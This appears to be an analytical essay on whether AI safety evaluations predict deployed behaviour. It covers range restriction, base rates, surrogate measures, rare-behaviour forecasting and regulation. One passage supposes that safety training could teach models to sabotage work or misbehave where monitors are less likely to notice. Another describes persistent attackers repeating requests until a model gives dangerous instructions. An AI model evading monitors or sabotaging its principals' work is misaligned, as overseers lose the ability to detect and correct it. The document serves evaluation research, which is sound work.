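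Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of an agent's tools, giving it the original session and a copy of the code. A judge model then tried to pick the real session from each pair. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had neither resource and 49.5% when it had both, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had tuned the prompts for both the simulator and the judge. The simulated sessions looked realistic to that judge, but this does not establish that forecasts based on them will be accurate.

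### A narrow range of models

Evaluators often compare only the leading models, whose scores are close together. This lowers the correlation between scores and outcomes even if the test works as well as ever. If the relation is linear and the scatter around it stays the same, the new correlation is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where r is the correlation in the full range of models and u is the new spread of scores as a fraction of the old. With an r of 0.60 and a u of 0.30, this is 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22.

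Psychologists call this range restriction, and it increases the number of models a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual significance level, a study needs about 20 models if the correlation is 0.60, but about 160 if it is 0.22. That is far more than the number of leading models at any one time.

Release decisions make it harder to check whether a test predicts behaviour in use. If companies hold back models with bad scores, the only outcomes on record come from models that passed. A weak correlation between scores and behaviour among released models is therefore poor evidence that the test is useless for screening. The test also may not help in choosing between two leading models, even if scores correlate strongly with behaviour across models of every quality.

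### Rare dangers

Suppose 2% of models are dangerous and a test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models, or about 16%, are dangerous.

Labelling every model safe would be correct 98% of the time, making it more accurate than the test, but it would miss every dangerous model. Accuracy is therefore a bad way to score forecasts of rare dangers. The test is still useful because an alarm raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to 16%, and a pass lowers it to about 0.2%. An alarm would justify a second, more expensive test or cheap safeguards more easily than a ban.

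Rarity also makes the 90% figure hard to check. Researchers would need about 1,000 models to expect 20 dangerous ones, and even if the test caught 18 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from roughly 70% to 97%.

### Stand-ins for outcomes that nobody can wait for

Evaluators use stand-ins for catastrophes, such as experts' ratings or novices' success in a laboratory. These can correlate well with the real outcome and still mislead people about an intervention. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example from medicine.

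After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing they would save lives. CAST tested this belief by randomly assigning patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats had already responded to drug treatment, so the drugs were working by the stand-in measure. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

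The extra heartbeats predicted death in untreated patients, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, some of them deadly. To trust a stand-in measure, researchers need to know that an intervention that improves the measure also improves the real outcome, and a correlation among untreated patients cannot establish that.

Safety training is also an intervention, so it may change how well one behaviour predicts another. Suppose that models which often give harmful replies in chat are also more likely to sabotage a company's work. Training that reduces the harmful replies might also reduce sabotage, leave it unchanged, or teach models to misbehave where monitors are less likely to notice. To find out which, researchers would have to measure sabotage, or something very close to it, in models that have had the training.

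### Average and consistent performance

A forecast also depends on which aspect of a model's performance matters in use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. The weakest model's score for being right at least once was 80 percentage points higher than its score for being right every time.

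Models with the same 97% average can have very different patterns of failure. If errors are random, a model will complete 20 tasks in a row without an error only about 54% of the time. If the errors all fall on the same 3% of tasks, people who never need those tasks will find the model perfectly reliable. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had failed in trial runs, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. The benchmark doesn't test safety either, but the distinction between random and concentrated errors also applies to an agent that must never delete the wrong file.

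Repeating a harmful request makes the attacker more likely to succeed. If a model gives dangerous instructions on 1% of attempts, the probability that it does so at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A 99% refusal rate on single attempts therefore poorly predicts whether a persistent person can get dangerous instructions.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from small samples

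In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate risks that are too rare to appear in a test. They estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording whether it produced one. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a probability of one in a thousand. The highest probability in a set of queries usually rises as the set gets larger, and Jones and colleagues found that it tends to rise in a regular way.

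If p is the highest probability in a set, then −ln p tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. In this invented example the factor is two thirds:

| Queries | Highest probability (p) | −ln p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 6.9 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.6 | measured |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.1 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | 2.0 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten most dangerous queries in each small set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but a test that recorded only successes might have recorded none. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

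The method assumes that the queries in the test come from the same source as the queries in use. Jones and colleagues ensured this by having a model write all of them. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, so their queries may not fit the assumption. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while a popular model handles billions a day.

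OpenAI's simulation uses more realistic queries but is less able to detect very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing an example. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for it, though they point out that no sample of old conversations will reveal a danger that arises only from a new ability.

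Another approach is to generate examples of the rare behaviour directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing likely conversations in which a given model shows a chosen behaviour. None of the earlier training methods it covers beat the simple baseline of generating conversations until enough examples turn up and then training the model on those. If a behaviour occurs once in a million conversations, collecting 100 examples this way takes about 100 million conversations, so the baseline requires a great deal of computation for the behaviours that evaluators worry about most.

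### Ability scales and new tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task it has not attempted. They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands a task can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a subject or understanding what other people believe. A language model uses each rubric to rate every task on a scale from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

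In a simplified example of theirs, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands more of the second ability than the model has. This comparison gives a reason for the failure as well as a forecast. Unlike the difficulties in item response theory, the task ratings do not depend on which other models took the test.

Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 models. A separate program trained on the ratings predicted each model's successes better than programs that used the text of the questions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. According to *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, which was involved in the research, the predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

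How good 88% is depends on how often the model succeeds. If the model answers 80% of questions correctly, someone who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. The gain over the other prediction programs is therefore better evidence for the scales than the 88%.

The scales could help predict whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, if the task's demands fall within the range of those already rated. They don't measure whether it would agree to do so. Zhou and colleagues say that others could add scales for tendencies that affect safety, but Jung and colleagues' results on letters and housing advice suggest that tendencies may carry over between tasks much less predictably than skills do.

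### What official rules require

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* lists the EU AI Act and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk framework among the official frameworks that increasingly use benchmark results. These frameworks differ considerably in the evidence they require about those results.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to include adversarial testing. The article does not mention validity. A standard protocol would make results easier to compare, but developers could all follow it and still measure the wrong thing.

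The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, is more demanding. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity here roughly means that results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment, which is close to the question OpenAI tried to answer in its study. Signatories also commit to monitoring after release, which could supply outcomes to compare with earlier scores, but the code sets no standard for how closely the two should match.

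NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is also voluntary, advises organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, test it in conditions similar to its actual use, and document how far the results generalise. A 2024 supplement on generative AI warns against extrapolating from narrow or anecdotal tests.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use, and must summarise the assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law does not require them to provide evidence that their assessments predict anything, or to forecast how often a model will misbehave and later publish the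 actual rate.

### Acting before the evidence is in

There is good reason to demand evidence that a safety test predicts behaviour outside the test. A test can look reasonable and agree with similar tests but still rank models wrongly, as the questionnaires on prejudice did. Without a record of forecasts, neither a regulator nor the developer can tell whether a safety test has this flaw.

The usual reply is that decisions can't wait. A company needs several releases to build up a record, and by then its models may have changed so much that the record no longer applies. Laboratory trials of biological uplift already lag behind the models by more than a year. For the worst harms, waiting for the outcome would mean acting only after the disaster had happened.

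Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that current kinds of evaluation can ever reliably forecast future abilities. They describe how company safety frameworks rely on precursor abilities, which are less dangerous skills that are supposed to appear first and give developers time to prepare. But nobody can guarantee that order, and if one improvement in training produces the precursor and the dangerous ability together, developers will get no warning.

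Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can indicate the latest point at which someone must act, but that they should not be the main way of making sure AI is safe. On this view, the lack of predictive evidence is a reason to take precautions earlier, not a reason for a company to treat a low score from an unvalidated test as sufficient on the grounds that no better evidence will arrive in time.

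For common and fairly mild harms, a company can test a forecast without delaying a release much. It can write the forecast down, open the model to some of its users first, and compare the forecast with what happens. If the expected rate is 20 harmful replies per 100,000, half a million replies will contain about 100 cases, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. A large service produces that many replies very quickly. At a rate of one in ten million, the same precision would take a billion replies, and a grader would have to examine all of them without raising many false alarms.

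The more severe the harm, the less a staged release can help, because even one case may be too many. When a company cites a low score as a reason to remove protections, regulators could still ask for evidence that the test has predicted behaviour before. They could usually waive that requirement when the company cites a high score as a reason to add protections, since an unnecessary precaution tends to do much less harm than a missed danger.
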